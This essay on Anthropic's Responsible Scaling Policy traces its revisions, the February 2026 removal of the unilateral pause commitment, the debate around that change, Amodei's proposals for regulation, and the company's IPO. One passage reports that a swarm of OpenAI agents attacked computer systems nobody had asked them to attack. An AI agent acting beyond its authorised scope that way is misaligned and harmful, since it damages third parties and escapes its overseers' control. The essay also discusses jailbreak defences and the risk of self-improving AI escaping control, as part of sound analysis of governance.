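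Governments did build on the policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks. They write that these frameworks were a foundation for two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and for the EU AI Act. A code of practice spells out what the European law requires for the most capable models.

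In 2026 Karnofsky judged that a requirement to have something like an RSP was a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing. He did not think any law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protective measures or a pause under stated conditions. He had noticed that policymakers cared enormously about what companies could do without slowing down much, and that it was far easier to require a practice that developers already followed.

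A commenter replied that the EU code already required a conditional pause. Under its Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". He also pointed out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to have and follow safety frameworks, and asked what kind of law would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments.

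The American laws, as described, would not have stopped it, because the developer writes the framework that it must follow. If the developer removes a demanding promise, regulators cannot enforce that promise. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has published a separate document to meet its legal obligations, so the RSP may not be the document that legally binds the company.

The European rule is stronger, because a developer can't remove the condition by rewriting its own policy. But the commenter himself described the test of acceptability as RSP methodology, which leaves much of the judgement to the developer. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos expected enforcement to be gradual, with significant effects by mid-2026. The commenter who had reassessed Hubinger's essay doubted that the EU had enough leverage over technology companies for its rules to last. Karnofsky's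 judgement is too sweeping about the wording of the European rules, but it is probably fair about how much pressure any regulator was applying.

The political outcome was closer to the weaker of Karnofsky's two cases. Legislators could copy the form of company policies, but the policies did not make them willing to add strict demands. It is much harder to tell whether the policies prevented something better. One critic argued in 2026 that advocates should have told governments from the start that AI was moving too fast, and pressed for limits on the computing power used in training. He estimated that about 60 percent of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into plans built around tests and conditional commitments. Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no political appetite for limits on training runs, and that events counted even more heavily against campaigning for an immediate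 pause. The critic answered that support for slowing down was about what he had expected in 2023, or slightly higher. Neither could show what a large campaign for a pause would have achieved, because nobody had run one with comparable resources.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing by law

Anthropic had asked for little more than the laws contained. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data about AI's effects on jobs. He conceded that these measures were not enough, but said they had felt like all that was possible. Williams and Freund had already argued that a company that says it cannot stop alone because of competition should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

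In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the rate at which they improved their models. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way, and asked governments to seek global coordination. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Karnofsky had thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from those models.

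Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei's second essay partly answered him, since it gave the government much more power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that the law should require:

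- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
- testing by government agencies or organisations they license
- evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly an employee's access
- government power to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk
- a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help to build its successors

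These rules would be much stricter than the state laws. They would let a government enforce the conditional stop that Hubinger had wanted, and someone other than the developer would make the decision. Christiano and Karnofsky had hoped company policies would lead in this direction. But the reasons Amodei gave in September were that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. RSPs probably did more to make such rules practical than to motivate them. Amodei gave METR, which had promoted RSPs, as an example of an organisation that could supply the evaluators.

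Lifland supported the assessments, testing and evaluators, and liked the waiting period but wanted a longer one. The AI Futures Project modeled the rule as starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, however small. In that model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

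Anthropic also took two voluntary steps. It promised to try a 14-day waiting period, which the group expects to delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the acceleration. It also delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Lifland, Anthropic postponed one large training run by six weeks while the rest of its research continued. Using its model, the group estimates an effect of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Better algorithms make up for most of the lost time, as they do when a pause covers only training.

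Lifland also disagreed with Amodei about conditions themselves. Amodei wanted to block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, which is essentially an RSP with the force of law. The AI Futures Project preferred to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Officials can check such a cap without deciding whether a particular model is safe. Lifland thought such decisions would inevitably be contested because the science of risk assessment was too immature. He still wanted the government to be able to block a model because he trusted companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

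## Whether a company's promise to pause can hold

Until a government can block a dangerous model, a conditional pause depends on the developer's own policy, and people have understood such policies in different ways. Some read them as unilateral commitments, under which a company stops when its protective measures fall behind, whatever its competitors do. Others assume an escape clause that lets the company continue if less careful competitors are pressing ahead. A policy can also set out what the whole industry should do without committing the company to do it alone. Many people read Anthropic's early policy as a unilateral commitment, but since February 2026 the policy's strictest requirements have been recommendations to the industry.

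### The price of an escape clause

METR set strict conditions on the escape clause it suggested in 2023. A developer could use it only if it believed its rivals' continued scaling posed an unacceptable risk, and only after exhausting other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It also had to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. While using the clause, it would keep testing its models and working with governments on limits for everyone.

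Few companies would want to make that admission, so the clause discouraged casual use. A company that did use it would at least have warned the public. But METR assumed that a developer would know when its model had become dangerous.

### What became of the parts Christiano praised

Christiano called Anthropic's 2023 policy a significant step in the right direction, though a long way from ideal, and wanted other developers to do at least as well. He singled out four features, and the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) records how the company later changed them.

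| What Christiano praised in 2023 | What Anthropic did later |
|---|---|
| Specific test results that would move the company to ASL-3 | Version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced fixed tests with a duty to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability |
| A stated goal for ASL-3 security | Version 2.2 (May 2025) excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop |
| A duty to define ASL-4 before scaling past ASL-3 | Version 2.1 (March 2025) dropped it |
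| Early guidance on ASL-4, including security against determined states | Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced it with recommendations for the whole industry |

Some of these changes were sensible. Christiano had called the original tests extremely rough, and a requirement to show that a model is far from danger can be stricter than a fixed test. Anthropic said it excluded insiders because the danger it had in mind at ASL-3 required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

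Still, Anthropic was changing rules that bound only itself. Christiano had thought that requiring board approval for changes was much better than nothing, because it ensured a deliberate decision, though he would have preferred independent oversight. Under version 3.4, the board still decides on changes and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, and it must approve the reviewers, but the policy does not give it a veto over changes to the rules.

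### The grey zone

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and started pressing for a rewrite that February. When the rewrite came out a year later, he published his own account and took significant responsibility for the change.

Karnofsky thought the old policy had made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without such a policy. Researchers there prioritized classifiers, separate systems that screen for dangerous uses, largely because of the policy. Deploying them also took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, which was easier to get with a public goal. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort.

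He thought the policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security work and limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But he worried that the focus on protecting weights had drawn effort away from many smaller improvements that would protect the company more broadly.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. A reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, since the company had called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold.

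Karnofsky explained that Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this situation the grey zone. He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

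Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy tolerates a 1 percent risk and the evidence is consistent with a risk anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. The developer has to stop if the policy requires it to show that its model is safe, but can continue if the policy requires stopping only once somebody shows danger. Even with more testing, it may be a long time before anyone knows whether the risk exceeds 1 percent. METR's escape clause doesn't help much, because this developer cannot honestly announce that it knows of an immediate catastrophic risk.

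In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's first threshold for automating AI research. But it said that this, too, was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked.

### Why ASL-4 looked out of reach

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to need their weights protected against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cited RAND, an American research institute, which had concluded that security against the best-resourced states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

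Karnofsky also said that the people assessing the models knew that declaring one over the line would require a pause that could badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that protective measures were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

This is a serious problem with a unilateral commitment, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic had to drop the commitment. A company that assesses its own models will be tempted to judge them leniently whenever a strict judgement is expensive. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and let somebody else assess the models. Karnofsky wanted outside review, but he considered it experimental and had trouble finding reviewers with the expertise and no ties to the company. Under the new policy, Anthropic must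 obtain a full outside review only when a report both covers models that have reached a very high capability threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Karnofsky thought the threshold should ideally be lower.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if only one developer paused, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety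 Pledge*, citing Time magazine, reported that Amodei and the board had approved the new policy unanimously.

Three things took the old commitment's place:

- recommendations for the whole industry, which describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make at each level of capability
- a roadmap of public safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not regard as hard commitments
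- risk reports every three to six months, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain whether the benefits justify it

The risk reports preserve some of METR's conditions for continuing. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and continues partly because other developers would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The board and the Trust must both approve such a report. But Anthropic does not have to exhaust the alternatives first, as METR's clause required, or tell the government directly that its scaling is no longer safe.

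Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, which was the main worry in 2023. Karnofsky expected these promises to do little good or harm, since a company rarely knows enough about its competitors' models and precautions.

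Later versions kept this structure. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 says that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.4 also states that a model has not crossed the threshold for automated research if AI help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. The promises about competitors would not apply in that case.

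Some early evidence supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals motivate people better than impossible ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months before its deadline. The goal was to match the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. Under its old policy, it had to answer a harder question, whether its protections were good enough to continue.

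### Karnofsky's case against binding oneself

Karnofsky thought companies should seldom make rigid commitments because they can't foresee the circumstances in which they will have to keep them. A badly chosen rule can divert safety staff from more useful work, encourage people to follow its wording but not its purpose, and turn others against safety measures in general. He had also expected that revising a company's policy would be much easier than it proved to be at Anthropic.

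Competition was a further reason. Karnofsky thought some companies not far behind Anthropic would see its pause as an opportunity. Some people instead think AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would prefer to stop together but each fears stopping alone. A pause in the grey zone would look like a false alarm, and might help competitors recruit staff and raise money. He also thought a company that had fallen behind might find it harder to persuade others to accept a pause backed by regulation, because the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw.

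He wrote that a unilateral pause could be right as a way of sounding the alarm, depending on the evidence of danger and on who would find it convincing. He had a private document on the circumstances that might call for one, but had very little confidence that he could turn them into a rule. He also would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

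Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model showed that a company could slow down somewhat without such a rule. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, though they would view a pause of several years differently.

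Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of training and moved its computing power to the next stage of work. Jacob Young thought an insider would expose such a deception. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This promise is also unilateral, though its only condition is what Anthropic believes.

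### What employees had told people

Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the strategy behind RSPs, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI, they disputed that it had made one and said the RSP was the explicit commitment he should hold it to. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He also said the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

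The critics also quoted a 2023 comment in which Evan Hubinger defended the policy by saying it made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions had been very clear in the text, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. One critic thought the two questions were inseparable, because the condition that mattered most was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea when the time came, and they could change the policy if they didn't.

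Hubinger read the document correctly, but the critic was right about how much it could guarantee. A company can always change a voluntary policy, so the strength of the promise depended entirely on how much breaking it would damage the company's reputation. The employees' assurances increased that potential damage by giving people more reason to rely on the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly argues that walking back a promise hurts a company even if the promise was not a hard commitment and the reason for breaking it is strong.

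### Was a voluntary pause ever the aim?

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his core goals, and his 2023 post supports this. In it, he presented agreement on conditional pauses as a way to get well-designed, well-enforced regulation. He later pointed out that this would have been a strange emphasis if he had hoped companies would stop voluntarily.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, is less clear. It defines an if-then commitment as a promise to have certain protective measures in place once a model has a certain capability, and to delay development if necessary. A commenter thought it would be odd to read into that definition an unstated exception for when competitors do not delay. But later in the paper, Karnofsky recommends that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for that case. The definition alone could easily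 have misled readers, though anyone who read the whole paper would have known that he did not expect companies to stop at any cost.

Christiano had put more weight on the pause. In 2023 he wrote that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by "increasing the probability of a pause" if protective measures could not keep up. METR had also argued that people who wanted a moratorium should support RSPs, because good tests would halt development when dangerous capabilities appeared. Karnofsky presented his claim as an account of his own aims, and it is fair as such, but other people had favored RSPs partly because they might lead to a pause.

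### Political will and money

Karnofsky treated the lack of support for strict regulation as a fact that Anthropic had to work with. One commenter replied that political will depends partly on what developers say, and that Amodei had helped to make a pause seem unthinkable. The commenter thought that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up measures that were good for human survival, the company should say so as loudly as possible and call a pause both possible and desirable. Another regretted that Karnofsky agreed only in a single sentence, deep in a long post, that the world could not leave safety up to the companies. A defender answered that the new policy was itself a way to promote regulation, because it made the risks more visible and set out what the whole industry would need to do.

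Amodei later called for a legally enforced slowdown, which met part of this demand. His call also suggests that Anthropic was freer to speak out than Karnofsky's account implied, although public concern had grown by then.

Another commenter was astonished that people could discuss the change at such length without mentioning money. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and Karnofsky would benefit through his wife. Karnofsky had earlier expected his advocacy to lower the value of her equity. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that expectation, because it removed a promise that could have stopped the company from training new models. This financial interest is a reason for caution about the parts of his case that depend on private knowledge, such as how much the old policy was distorting the company's work. It does not refute his arguments about competitors, which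 outsiders can judge for themselves.

Anthropic's share sale followed on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort behind a statement against the company, released the day before the sale. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to the same source. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while itself warning that such AI could escape human control, as the Center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories range from safety researchers to people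 who want AI to advance faster, so the statement is stronger evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for a binding pause.
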